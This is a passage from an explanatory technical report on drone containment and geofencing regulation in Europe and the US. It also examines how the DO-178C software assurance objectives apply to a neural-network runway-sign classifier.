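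The autopilot and the termination system may share a power supply. If the battery dies, both systems fail, but the UAV comes down inside the operational volume, so containment still holds. A supply that delivers the wrong voltage, however, might make the autopilot malfunction and destroy the termination system while the motors still turn. EASA requires the designer to rule out this failure.

The two position systems don't have to use different technology. EASA considered it disproportionate to require this of a device that only has to work 99 times in 100. Two identical satellite receivers are therefore enough, even though they share the weakness that led Safeguard's designers to try ground transmitters. Errors that affect both receivers can be fairly common before the device exceeds one failure in 100. An applicant who wanted credit for one failure in 10,000 could not justify identical receivers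 this way.

Because of segregation, EASA also treats the paragraph's second and third requirements, on single failures and development errors, as met. An autopilot error alone can't take the UAV beyond the buffer because the termination system still works, and an error in the termination system alone can't do so while the autopilot is flying normally. Neither the cheap autopilot nor the termination system therefore needs DO-178C evidence for containment. For the termination system, this leaves testing to find any mistakes its developers made.

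### What the tests can show

The method requires at least ten activations on the bench, ten on the ground after installation, and twenty in flight. Half of the flights are at the lowest height and half at the highest, at various distances and directions from the antenna. The team may record the signal in flight without cutting the motors, so most of these tests, like Safeguard's early flights, check the decision to terminate but not the fall. The flight tests are optional for UAVs under 900 grams.

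Every test must pass in one unbroken series. After a failure, the team must find the cause, record it and start again from the bench tests. This prevents a developer from repeating a series until it happens to pass.

Forty successes in a row support a failure probability below about 7%, by the same statistics as the 3/T rule. Demonstrating less than one failure in 100 takes about 300 successes. A last group of tests can supply them. In these, the team triggers the installed system as many times as it expects to over the product's life, including pre-flight and maintenance checks. For a UAV that flies 250 days a year for two years, that means at least 500 activations. A manufacturer who declares a shorter life needs fewer, so the strength of the evidence depends partly on the declared life.

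Repeatedly activating one unit also gives little evidence about causes of failure that the tests don't vary, such as corrosion after a winter outdoors. EASA claims only that the checklist and tests together make it reasonable to credit the figure. Operators must log flight hours and failed activations, and report to the authority if the observed rate is worse than one in 100 hours.

sUAS News' *EASA publishes AMC for “enhanced containment” provisions* reports the practical consequence. A manufacturer or operator who follows the method can simply declare compliance. Anyone who prefers a different approach needs a design verification report, for which EASA examines the design itself.

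### How wide the buffer has to be

The method also gives a simple way to size the ground risk buffer:

buffer = D1 + D2

D1 is the distance the UAV covers before termination takes effect, with three seconds allowed for the pilot and the equipment to react. D2 is the distance it covers afterwards on its way down. In the following examples, termination happens at a height of 60 metres, and the speeds include any tailwind.

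| UAV | Speed over the ground | D1 | D2 | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multirotor, falling without drag | 15 m/s | 45 m | 52 m | 97 m |
| Multirotor with a parachute, descending at 5 m/s in a 7 m/s wind | 15 m/s | 45 m | 92 m | 137 m |
| Fixed-wing, descending at 9 degrees | 25 m/s | 75 m | 379 m | 454 m |

The parachute figure includes a 10% addition that EASA prescribes to allow for the UAV's speed when the parachute opens.

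A 9-degree descent covers about 6.3 metres for each metre of height. The gliding UAV in the Safeguard example, which travels 600 metres from a height of 60 metres, would land 221 metres beyond the calculated distance. The 9-degree option therefore suits a system that spoils the glide as well as stopping the engine. Manufacturers of other fixed-wing aircraft would do better to use EASA's alternative and measure D2 in tests.

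### Objections to the method

EASA had proposed a more demanding version in December 2021. sUAS News' *Proposed Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511 MOC Light-UAS.2511-01* describes its two methods for calculating how many people could live in the adjacent area. EASA's *MOC Light-UAS-2511-01 Comment Response Document* contains 114 pages of objections and answers.

The population limits drew some of the strongest criticism. Boreal, a French manufacturer of long-range fixed-wing UAVs, pointed out that nobody had defined where the adjacent area ended. If it extended as far as the UAV could fly, a limit of 100 people per square kilometre would rule out almost any UAV with a range of more than a few dozen kilometres, because Europe has hardly any areas that large with so few people. EASA resolved the complaint by removing the limits from the method, but operators now have to use SORA to find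 out how many people in the adjacent area are too many for an escape rate of 10⁻⁵.

Azur Drones and the delivery company Wing complained, in nearly identical words, that EASA had acted without coordinating with JARUS, which was rewriting the containment part of SORA at the time. They also argued that EASA was adding obligations that belonged in legislation, and that it had shown no safety problem in operations already approved under the French and Spanish national schemes. EASA then revised the text with the national authorities that had commented, but it didn't produce evidence of a safety problem. The absence of accidents in a few national schemes wouldn't prove much either, since fatal escapes should be very rare even with mediocre containment.

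Others thought the method too lenient. Abionica Solutions wanted a competent third party to check any claim of enhanced containment, since otherwise the evidence would be no stronger than for basic containment. EASA refused because it had deliberately made the checklist simple enough for a declaration. An inspector can check whether a device has its own receiver far more easily than whether an autopilot's code is sound. But this simplicity helps only if someone checks, and a declaration leaves that to the authority's later oversight.

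Skydio, an American UAV manufacturer, and several others asked EASA to replace "flight termination system" with "means to terminate the flight", so that the text wouldn't prescribe one kind of product. One of their examples was a stick combination on the pilot's normal controller that stops the rotors. This would help a pilot who still has control, but the command uses the same radio link as every other command, so it could fail when a fault in that link causes the UAV to fly away. EASA kept its wording. It agreed that a manufacturer could instead show that the whole UAV tolerates any single failure, but left that option out of the method because it requires more analysis than a declaration can cover.

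### SORA 2.5 and three grades of containment

Earlier versions of SORA had two grades of containment, basic and enhanced. JARUS's *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024), released in May 2024, has three: low, medium and high. It also moved containment to its own step, before the list of safety objectives. EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) adopted a European version in September 2025. National authorities could keep accepting applications under the old edition for a while. Norway did so until 31 March 2026, according to Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025).

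The new edition defines the adjacent area that Boreal had asked about. It extends as far as the UAV could fly in three minutes at top speed, but never less than 5 kilometres or more than 35. The operator works out the average population density there and checks for large outdoor crowds within a kilometre of the operational volume. The grade then depends on these figures, the UAV's size and the SAIL. For a UAV up to 3 metres across, with no credit for people being sheltered indoors, the density limits work as follows:

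| | Under 500 people/km² | Under 5,000 | Under 50,000 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL I and II | Low | Medium | High | Out of scope |
| SAIL III | Low | Low | Medium | Out of scope |
| SAIL IV | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| SAIL V and VI | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The riskiest operations need the lowest grade of containment because a higher SAIL already requires better evidence that the UAV won't go out of control, so safety depends less on containment. If an operation is "out of scope", the operator must move it, raise its SAIL or abandon it.

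EASA gives an example with sheltering, which loosens the limits. A UAV 2.5 metres across flies at up to 30 metres per second in a SAIL III operation. It could cover 5.4 kilometres in three minutes, and the land within that distance averages between 1,000 and 4,000 people per square kilometre. Low containment is enough if there is no crowd of more than 40,000 within a kilometre.

Each grade has its own technical requirements:

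| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the operational volume | Less than 10⁻³ per flight hour, or no probable single failure that causes it | Same as low | Less than 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, or no remote single failure that causes it |
| Leaving the ground risk buffer | No separate requirement | No single failure may cause it | Same as medium |
| Software and electronics whose errors could take the UAV past the buffer | No separate requirement | Developed to a recognised standard or method | Same as medium |

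A remote failure is rarer than a probable one. It is unlikely to happen to a given UAV but will happen several times across the fleet. Every grade requires the operator to end the flight immediately when the UAV leaves the operational volume.

The medium grade thus keeps the single-failure and development requirements of Light-UAS.2511 almost unchanged, and EASA's first suggested method for meeting them is still an independent termination system. The high grade sets a stricter limit on how often the UAV may leave the operational volume. A termination system that acts only after the UAV has left does not help meet that limit. EASA suggests a tether, which would meet it but would remove most of the UAV's usefulness.

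At the low grade, the buffer can usually be as wide as the flight height. The multirotor at 60 metres would therefore need a 60-metre buffer instead of a 97-metre one. It would travel 52 metres horizontally as it fell, which leaves 8 metres, or about half a second of flight, for anyone to react. The medium and high grades require the operator to include delays, wind and likely failures in the calculation. A wider buffer may include more people and raise the ground risk class, so the operator may have to repeat the assessment from an earlier step.

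The required evidence also depends on the grade. According to EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), a declaration is enough at the low grade. At medium, the operator's declaration must refer to the evidence, and the operator must submit that evidence unless it came from a method EASA has published. At high, the UAV's designer needs a design verification report from EASA. The note also says that the old edition was sometimes stricter on containment, so some operators could benefit from moving to the new one.

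Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) applies similar technical criteria with more scrutiny. Under its *COR*, the CAA assesses the operator's evidence even at the low grade. The applicant must also consider whether outside hazards, such as ice, hail and lightning, could make two supposedly independent systems fail together. This requirement addresses the mistake that Watchkeeper's designers made about their two airspeed probes.

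Neither authority requires assured geofence software as such. A crop-spraying company with a SAIL II UAV may need either software developed to a standard or a device that makes such software unnecessary at one farm but not at the next, because more people live around the first.

### What geo-awareness requires

Regulation (EU) 2019/945 sorts open-category UAVs into classes by weight and features. Classes C1, C2 and C3, which between them cover most camera UAVs of up to 25 kilograms, must have a geo-awareness function. The manufacturer has to provide three things:

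- a way to load and update data on the zones that national authorities have published, without corrupting it
- an alert to the pilot when the UAV detects a possible breach of a zone's limits
- an alert when the UAV's positioning is too poor for the function to work properly

Nothing in this list makes the UAV stop, turn or stay on the ground. The pilot remains responsible for knowing the zones and staying out of them. A manufacturer may add a function that blocks entry, but the function must work smoothly with the flight controls without making the flight less safe, and must alert the pilot when it is blocking the UAV.

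The same regulation does require some limits that the UAV itself enforces. UAVs in these three classes must either be unable to climb more than 120 metres above the take-off point or have a system that limits their height to 120 metres or to a value the pilot selects. Class C6 UAVs, meant for certain standard operations outside the open category, must have a means of staying inside a volume that the operator programs, but that volume does not necessarily exclude a nearby airport.

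Limiting a UAV's height above its take-off point is much easier than keeping it out of a zone. A height limit needs no map, and a UAV that stops climbing can hover. Enforcing a zone boundary requires current data, and a fixed-wing UAV that reaches the boundary has to turn. A new restriction can also appear around a UAV while it is in the air. A warning lets the pilot decide what the UAV should do then, and the pilot can at least see whether there is somewhere safe to land.

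Manufacturers show compliance with the kind of evidence used for consumer products. They prepare technical documentation and test results, and for these classes an independent notified body either examines the design and a specimen or approves the manufacturer's quality system. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark and class label on the UAV. The regulation sets no assurance level for the software and no limit on how often a warning may fail to appear. An examiner can check that the alert works for a sample zone, but this gives little evidence of how it will behave with an unusual polygon or an out-of-date file.

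### DJI replaces its no-fly zones with warnings

DJI, a Chinese company and the largest maker of small UAVs, went further than this for about a decade. It introduced no-fly zones in 2013 (Leswing, 2015). DJI's UAVs compared their position from satellite navigation with a stored map, warned the user and would not enter a restricted area, according to Fortune (2015).

The zones had several grades, listed in heliguy's *DJI Removes Majority Of Its Drone Geofencing Restrictions*. In red zones, the UAV wouldn't fly unless DJI unlocked it. In blue zones, a user with a verified account could remove the restriction. Grey zones limited the UAV's height or triggered a warning, and yellow zones only triggered a warning.

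DJI drew its geofencing zones itself. The Swiss aviation office, BAZL, warned in *Geofencing DJI* (2023) that they might not match the legal ones, so a flight could be illegal even if the UAV was able to take off. DJI's restricted zones could also block a legal flight until the pilot asked the company to unlock them.

In January 2024, DJI began to replace its own zones with official data and to warn pilots instead of blocking their flights. heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones via software* lists Britain, Belgium, France and Germany as the first countries, followed by Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg in June and the rest of the EASA states in January 2025. On 13 January 2025, DJI also changed the former restricted zones in the United States to "Enhanced Warning Zones" based on FAA data (DJI, 2025).

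According to Videomaker's *DJI removes geofencing No Fly Zones*, DJI said it removed its zones because authorities now publish their own, pilots are better informed, and operators are responsible for their flights. The company also pointed to Remote ID, a broadcast that works like a number plate. In a statement reprinted in The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones*, DJI said Remote ID gives authorities the tools to enforce the rules.

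Critics replied that Remote ID doesn't make up for the loss of the geofence. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted areas* (2025) notes that pilots can switch Remote ID off on models under 250 grams, which the old geofence had also restricted. It cites a UAV of that size that damaged the wing of a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles. Investigators might have had no broadcast to help them find the pilot.

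That collision is good evidence about Remote ID but does little to support geofencing, because it happened in the week before DJI's American change, when the old system was still in place and failed to keep the UAV away. The better argument for blocking is that it prevents ordinary mistakes by stopping a careless beginner before takeoff, whereas Remote ID can help to find a pilot only afterwards. A warning will also stop some of those beginners, but not the ones who dismiss it. Nobody has published figures showing how many are in each group.

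DJI's old function would have done little to meet the containment rule. It ran on the UAV's own position data and flight controls, so it could not serve as the segregated system in EASA's method. It could keep a working UAV with an inattentive pilot out of forbidden airspace, but it could not stop a UAV that had lost its position or its controls. DJI removed a safeguard that was probably useful but that no regulator had required or assured.

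### The American position in December 2026

The United States has no general rule that a small UAV must refuse to enter forbidden airspace. After several close calls near John F. Kennedy Airport in 2015, Senator Chuck Schumer proposed requiring geofencing in every UAV sold in the country, but the bill stalled, as Leswing reports. Pilots must get permission to fly in controlled airspace, and the FAA relies on Remote ID and penalties to enforce this. DJI could therefore drop its restrictions without breaking any American rule.

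The FAA has so far approved flights beyond the pilot's sight operator by operator. It proposed a general rule, Part 108, on 7 August 2025. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* (2026) reports that the FAA missed an executive order's 1 February 2026 target for the final rule, after a long government shutdown and a reopened comment period. The law that ordered the rule allows 16 months from the proposal, so the deadline is 7 December 2026. Shortly before that date, AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reported that the rule was still not final. It had been with the White House office that reviews regulations since 10 July.

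Part 108 is still a proposal, so it imposes no containment or software requirement on anyone yet. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) describes it as performance-based, meaning that it sets results to achieve and leaves much of the method open. Manufacturers would declare that a design meets industry standards accepted by the FAA instead of obtaining a type certificate. The amount of evidence needed for a boundary function or an autopilot would depend heavily on which standards the FAA accepts.

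AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* (2026) reports that more than half of the original comments on the FAA's proposal concerned right of way, because the rule would sometimes make crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position give way to UAVs. The FAA reopened comments in January 2026 on right of way and on the equipment for detecting other aircraft. In July, Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, said the final text would be very close to what the public had already seen. He said the department had taken its time because it didn't want to tie the rule to one technology.

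## A runway-sign classifier tested against DO-178C

The bank limiter, Watchkeeper's envelope protection and Safeguard's boundary check all follow rules that engineers wrote. Rules for finding an airport sign in a camera image are much harder to write, so developers train a neural network on labelled images instead. Konstantin Dmitriev and Florian Holzapfel of the Technical University of Munich, with Johann Schumann of the contractor KBR at NASA's Ames Research Center, studied how much of DO-178C a developer can still follow when the software is a neural network.

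In 2021, Dmitriev and colleagues examined how the objectives for level D, the lowest level with any objectives, apply to trained networks in general. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel then built a runway-sign classifier and reported how they had addressed each objective in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*. They concluded that a developer can meet all the level D objectives by organising the work in a particular way. That conclusion depends heavily on level D requiring developers to show little about the software's internals.

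### One network with three possible uses

The classifier processes images from a forward-facing camera while an aircraft taxis. The network draws a box around each sign and labels it as a mandatory instruction (red background) or information (yellow background). Ordinary character-recognition software then reads the text. The system is hypothetical and is not designed for any particular aircraft.

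The required assurance level depends on what the aircraft does with the answer:

| Use | Why an error matters | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Reads signs aloud to the pilot | The pilot still sees the sign and controls the aircraft | D |
| Warns the crew, then brakes if they don't react | The aircraft may fail to stop, or may brake for no reason, though the pilot can override it | C |
| Guides an autonomous aircraft | The aircraft may taxi onto a runway in use | B or A |

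The team built the first version. A UAV that reads signs for itself belongs in the last row, because it has nobody on board to look out of the window. The level D result depends on a pilot being able to see outside, so it doesn't apply to such a UAV.

### Written requirements and simulated pictures

The network must find signs between 10 and 30 pixels high in colour pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, taken in normal light and clear visibility. It must handle at least three signs in a picture, answer within 100 milliseconds and find more than 95% of the signs. The team says it chose the figures for the overall system arbitrarily.

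Because these requirements are written down, a reader can check them with simple arithmetic. The system requirements call for recognising signs up to 75 metres away and up to 20 degrees to either side. At that distance, an image covering 40 degrees is about 55 metres wide, so each of its 128 pixels covers about 43 centimetres. A sign 10 pixels high would have to be over 4 metres tall, but real airport signs are closer to one metre. The network could therefore meet its own requirements without the system meeting the system requirements.

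The team calls the 95% figure "precision", but calculates it by dividing the number of correct detections by the number of signs present, which most engineers call recall. This figure doesn't count false alarms, so reporting extra signs wouldn't lower a network's score. The team checked for false alarms in a separate set of robustness tests, using pictures of text that wasn't on a sign and of signs in poor light or visibility. In those tests "no sign" was always an acceptable answer, so a network that never found anything would have passed, and the two sets of results need to be read together.

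The team found no public collection of airport sign pictures, so it generated its own in FlightGear, a flight simulator. A script placed the camera at varying distances and angles from signs at four American airports, in different weather and at different times of day, and labelled each picture automatically. The team kept 500 of about 1,000 pictures and split them at random into 55% for training, 15% for adjusting the training settings and 30% for testing. It also hand-labelled about 50 frames from online videos that pilots had filmed while taxiing.

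At first the network did worse on the test pictures than on those used to tune its settings. The team examined the failures and found misplaced boxes in the labels and too few examples of some conditions. It fixed these problems and retrained the network until it passed, with a final score above 99% on the simulated and real test pictures combined.

*Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, the team's slides from the TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics, describes the test set as independent, which is true only in a limited sense. The random division could put one picture of a sign in the training set and another, taken from a slightly different position, in the test set. Retraining until the network passes also makes the final score weaker evidence, because the network may improve on the test pictures without improving on the rest of the huge population they come from.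 By contrast, a programmer who fixes the missing radians conversion in the bank limiter can run the same test again, because the corrected line will work for every other speed too.

The real pictures are also too few to show that the classifier meets the requirement. By the 3/N rule, 50 pictures without an error would show only that the error rate is below about 6%, and the requirement is less than 5%. The team says it meant to demonstrate the method, not to test exhaustively, which is fair for a case study. It later used the same 50 pictures for further training, so a final version would need to be tested on new ones.

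### The level D objectives one by one

The 2021 workflow puts training outside the software process. Engineers train the network as part of system development, freeze its weights, and hand it to the software team. The team treats the network as the software's low-level requirements, since a list of multiplications and additions is detailed enough to write code from. The idea comes from DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C for projects in which engineers design a function as an executable model and derive the code from it.

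Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so nobody has to review or trace the weights. The team can still review the written requirements above the network and test against them in the usual way.

About half of the 26 objectives at level D concern planning, configuration management, quality assurance and dealings with the authority. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that these hardly depend on the technology, although storing large sets of pictures under version control takes some extra care. They set aside two of the other objectives, on separating software of different levels and on parameter files. The case study deals with the remaining eleven:

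| Objective | What the team did |
|---|---|
| High-level requirements exist | Wrote them, and counted the training pictures as part of them |
| They comply with the system requirements | Used one set of requirements for both levels, and reviewed the pictures against it |
| They are accurate and consistent | Reviewed the text and the pictures |
| They trace to the system requirements | Used one set for both levels, and traced the pictures to it by review |
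| Derived requirements go to the safety team | Treated every requirement as derived, because there was no aircraft project, and did no formal safety assessment |
| The code complies with the high-level requirements | Tested it on a PC with normal pictures |
| The code is robust | Tested it on a PC with abnormal pictures |
| Tests cover every high-level requirement | Reviewed the tests to confirm this |
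| A software architecture exists | Left out, because the network is a single block |
| The code is built and loaded on the target computer | Left out as conventional work |
| The code suits the target computer | Left out as conventional work |

The three testing objectives apply to the classifier almost as written, but it can pass with a few wrong answers, and nobody has to explain any particular one. If the bank limiter gave a wrong answer in one test out of twenty, engineers would look for the bug.

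The first four rows need reinterpretation. Dmitriev and colleagues use one set of requirements at two levels, so the comparison between the levels can't fail, and they count it as implicitly satisfied. But their paper contains separate system requirements, and the mismatch between 75 metres and 10 pixels is the sort of error the comparison is meant to catch. This weakness would be easy to fix, because both sets of requirements are ordinary text.

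Leaving out the target computer is harder to defend than it looks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that developers train networks with powerful tools that may be unsuitable for an aircraft, then run them on much smaller computers. The move can change the network's behaviour slightly. Conventional tests can detect the change, but scores from the PC don't automatically apply to the aircraft.

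### What the pictures specify

The network's first requirement refers to the FAA's standard for airport signs, which is exact enough that an inspector could check a real sign with a tape measure. The standard doesn't define which arrangements of pixels are pictures of a sign. In an image, glare can turn red into white, and a parked vehicle may hide half the sign.

Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues make the same argument about runways in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021). They say neither text nor a conventional model can describe every way a runway might look in different weather, in different light and through different sensors. Developers therefore collect many pictures and hope these will complete the specification.

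A picture of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 colour values. If each can take 256 levels, there are about 10 to the power of 118,000 possible pictures, compared with 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs to the bank limiter. Testers can't try every input in either case. They don't need to for the limiter, because they know its behaviour changes at 16.5 metres per second, where the low-speed check stops applying, and at about 17.3, where the formula first allows a bank of more than 25 degrees. Between those speeds the code works the same way, so one test can represent many inputs.

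For the classifier, nobody knows where one class of equivalent inputs ends and the next begins. The 275 or so training pictures give the right answer only for those pictures, and the training algorithm determines the output for every other input. Dmitriev and colleagues accept that the usual practice of testing one input to represent a whole class is not practical for networks.

Treating the pictures as requirements is still somewhat useful because reviewers can check whether each label is right, and the misplaced boxes show that such errors occur. Reviewers can't easily notice when a needed picture is missing from the collection. Written requirements can have gaps too, such as the missing rule for a wet pitot probe on Watchkeeper, but a reviewer reading a short list of rules is more likely to ask what happens when both probes are blocked.

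Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues made gaps in the data easier to find in a later version of the classifier, described in *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023). They wrote requirements for the data, covering airports, weather, time of day, distance and camera height, and tagged each picture with the conditions it met. A tool then counted the pictures for each requirement. The published counts by time of day add up to 552, the whole collection, but those for fair weather, rain, snow and fog add up to 480, so 72 pictures seem to have no weather tag. An outsider can notice this from the counts alone, as traceability is supposed to allow. However, the tags can reveal gaps only in conditions that someone thought to list.

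### Why weights don't trace to requirements

A reviewer can trace the limiter's setting of 16.5 metres per second to the wing's stall speed and a recorded margin, but can trace an individual weight in the classifier only to the training that produced it.

This is because the classifier is a convolutional network, which moves small grids of weights, called filters, across the whole picture. One filter might respond to vertical edges. The network applies the same weights at every position, whether it shows a red sign, a yellow sign, grass or tarmac, so a single weight contributes to nearly every answer. An engineer could correctly record a link from that weight to every requirement in the document, but the links would be useless.

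Vidot and colleagues conclude that developers can't use forward tracing to show that a trained network implements every requirement, because the network is one large expression with no part that corresponds to one requirement. Backward tracing fails too, even though the classifier could contain something like the limiter's leftover test-flight line. If nearly all the training pictures showed signs standing on grass, the network might have learned to rely on the grass. No separate weight represents that reliance, so reviewers can't find it and remove it.

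Derived requirements pose the same difficulty. When the limiter's programmers decided to return 25 degrees at low speed, they had to report the decision to the safety team. Training also sets many such behaviors, but nobody lists them. Dmitriev and colleagues say in the 2023 study that identifying a network's derived requirements directly is practically infeasible, so no one reports the network's reliance on grass to the safety team for assessment.

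Developers can record which pictures and settings produced each version of a network, and can reproduce the training if something goes wrong. After an accident, an investigator can use these records to find out where the weights came from, but not what they do.

### Full coverage from a single picture

Code that runs a simple network looks roughly like this:

```
for each layer:
    for each neuron:
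        total = bias
        for each input:
            total = total + weight * input
        if total > 0:   output = total
        else:           output = 0
```

Classifying one picture executes every line of the code. Some neurons usually have a positive total and others a negative one, so the same picture also makes the code's only decision come out both ways. That decision has only one condition, as in the limiter, so MC/DC requires no further tests. In this sketch, one picture is enough for the coverage that DO-178C requires at level A.

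Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input achieved 100% code coverage of a network. That coverage gives almost no information about how the network behaves. Replacing all the trained weights with random numbers would not change the coverage report, although the network could no longer recognise signs.

A coverage report can expose the limiter's leftover line because the unwanted behaviour has its own line of code. In a network, an unwanted behaviour is in the weights, and the line that multiplies by a weight has already run millions of times. The developer can still meet the coverage objective, but the report no longer helps find what the tests missed.

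*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* notes that level D requires no structural coverage analysis, so the first classifier avoided the problem of performing it.

Researchers have proposed measures for neural networks, such as the number of neurons that the tests activate. The Munich team lists these as candidates but says they need more analysis before anyone can relate them to assurance levels. They are also difficult to use in practice, because an engineer can read an unexecuted line of code to work out what it is for but can't do the same with an inactive neuron.

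### Small changes in the picture

Testing the limiter at 18 metres per second also gives evidence about its behaviour at 18.1, because the tester can calculate beforehand that the limit rises by about one degree. When the classifier reads one picture correctly, that is much weaker evidence that it will correctly read another that looks the same to a person.

A simplified network shows how this happens. Suppose it multiplies each of the 49,152 colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight and adds up the results. A total above zero means "sign". The weights are all 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative. Now change every colour value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital picture, which nobody would see. If the changes go up and down at random, they mostly cancel, and the total typically moves by about 0.01. If each change goes in the direction that raises the total,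 they all add up:

49,152 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 1.9

The second change is no more visible than the first, but its effect is over 200 times as large. A tester who tried only random noise would think the network was stable. Real networks have many layers, but each layer adds up many inputs in this way.

An attacker can calculate the worst combination of pixel changes. Weather is unlikely to produce that combination, though a wet lens or low sun alters thousands of pixels together in ways that aren't random. Vidot and colleagues describe methods that make networks less sensitive to such changes or prove that the answer stays the same within a small range of them. Each proof covers only small changes to one picture, so the developer still has to choose which pictures to use.

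Taking several pictures in a row doesn't solve the problem, because pictures taken within half a second show the same sign in the same light, and a frozen network that misses it once may well miss it every time. The camera takes ten pictures a second and the system may take half a second to respond, which leaves time for five. If the network missed 5% of signs, it would miss the same sign in all five pictures about three times in ten million, but that figure assumes each miss is independent.

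### How general the findings are

The objective-by-objective study covers one team's workflow and a small classifier, but a much larger group had already reached similar conclusions about the standards. In April 2021 a joint committee published SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988), a gap analysis that compares existing standards for aerospace systems, software and hardware with the way developers typically build learned components. The European edition is EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns*, which EUROCAE says is meant to explain how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" to certify AI in safety-critical systems.

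In their talk *EUROCAE WG114*, Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai (2021), leaders of the European half of the committee, say the committee has more than 500 members, who are engineers and researchers. They group the difficulties under specification, data, robustness and explainability, which closely match the classifier's problems. They also list an open question about how data sets might contribute to a specification. AIR6988 covers more standards than the Munich study, but Dmitriev and colleagues note that it doesn't discuss particular objectives in detail.

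The agreement is less independent than the number of papers suggests. Gabreau co-chaired the European group and co-wrote the survey by Vidot and colleagues. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) compared existing standards and guidelines with the committee's draft objectives for learned components. Only three of those standards and guidelines covered more than half of the objectives. Since the committee had written the objectives for its own new standard, a low score shows mainly that other groups had not yet addressed the same questions.

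The technical reasons why the method fits learned components poorly are stronger evidence than the number of people who agree that it does. For example, anyone can confirm that a single image runs all the code of a simple network. Four years after AIR6988, Bezzecchi and colleagues still list requirements, traceability, coverage and robustness as obstacles, and report that EASA and the FAA have endorsed the committee's concerns.

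A second case study at level D, *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), found some of the same problems in practice. It tested a network that identifies military and civilian vehicles from surveillance aircraft. The network met its accuracy requirements but performed worse with noise and in changed surroundings. Some images lacked information about lighting or weather, so the team couldn't fully judge how varied the images were. The network was also exposed to vehicles and conditions that were not represented in the training data.

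AIR6988 says that the existing standards are inadequate, and the Munich study says that a developer can meet them. These claims are compatible because a developer can meet a set of objectives without having good reason to trust the result. At level D, developers test software against its high-level requirements and provide little evidence about the rest. A few well-chosen tests cover most of what the bank limiter can do. The same kind of tests cover far less of the classifier's behaviour, so a level D network comes with weaker evidence than a level D program of a few lines. The argument for accepting the network anyway is that a failure would have only minor effects.

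### Can other evidence meet the intent?

Some engineers reply that traceability and coverage matter only as ways to show that the software does what it should and nothing harmful. They argue that a regulator should accept evidence about the data, the error rate and the network's robustness if it shows the same thing. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, an engineer named Ford describes how the avionics maker Collins Aerospace approached the FAA with its first such component. He says engineers verify a feature "by its behavior and its effect on system safety", whether or not it contains a neural network.

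The FAA has accepted a version of this argument for one function. In a talk about the sign classifier, Schumann said there was no recognised means of compliance for learned components, even at low criticality. Collins later proposed a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins documented the network's design, intended operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA approved this as a means of compliance at level D.

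That approval is useful to other applicants, but it offers little guidance on recognising signs. The Collins network replaces a conventional algorithm, as in Goodloe's fuel-management example, so engineers can check its answers against the old algorithm's on any flight. No older program reliably detects whether a picture contains a sign, so the sign classifier's testers need people or a simulator to supply the right answers.

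Statistics can fill part of this gap. Vidot and colleagues discuss bounds of the form

Pr(|r − r̂| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where r is the true error rate, r̂ is the error rate measured on a sample, ε is the largest difference the bound allows and δ is the chance that the bound is wrong. For test pictures that played no part in training, a standard formula gives ε = √(ln(2/δ)/2N) with N pictures. With 200 pictures and δ = 0.05, ε is nearly 10 percentage points. Getting it down to one point takes about 18,400 pictures. The formula also assumes that the test pictures are a fair sample of what the aircraft will meet, and simulated pictures of four airports are not a fair sample of the world's airports.

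Evidence of this kind is also hard to combine. Sridhar and colleagues score each part of the development, add up the weighted scores, and call a total of 80 to 90 "strong assurance". Four equally weighted parts with scores of 95, 95, 95 and 55 average 85, so good records could make up for poor verification. DO-178C doesn't average its objectives, and a developer who misses one has to justify that gap.

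### The argument for level C

The Munich team has extended the argument to the next higher design assurance level. In *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) proposed combining checks on the data with a redundant design. The 2023 study implemented this combination for the version that can brake the aircraft.

The new design runs two networks in parallel. The original was written in MATLAB and trained on images from the FlightGear simulator. A different person built the second in Python, with a different network design, and trained it on images from another simulator, X-Plane. A simple monitor compares their outputs and marks the result invalid if the networks assign a sign different classes or their bounding boxes overlap too little. The team argues that each network then needs only level D, while the system as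 a whole reaches level C.

Dmitriev and colleagues analysed 23 objectives, most of which apply at level C but not at D. They report meeting 14 directly and covering four by testing the trained networks instead of the final code. They justify the other five by the two-network design, arguing that two different networks are unlikely to make the same mistake. Those five include the objectives on traceability, derived requirements and statement coverage, which lose their meaning for a network. The team therefore hasn't found a way to trace weights or measure useful coverage.

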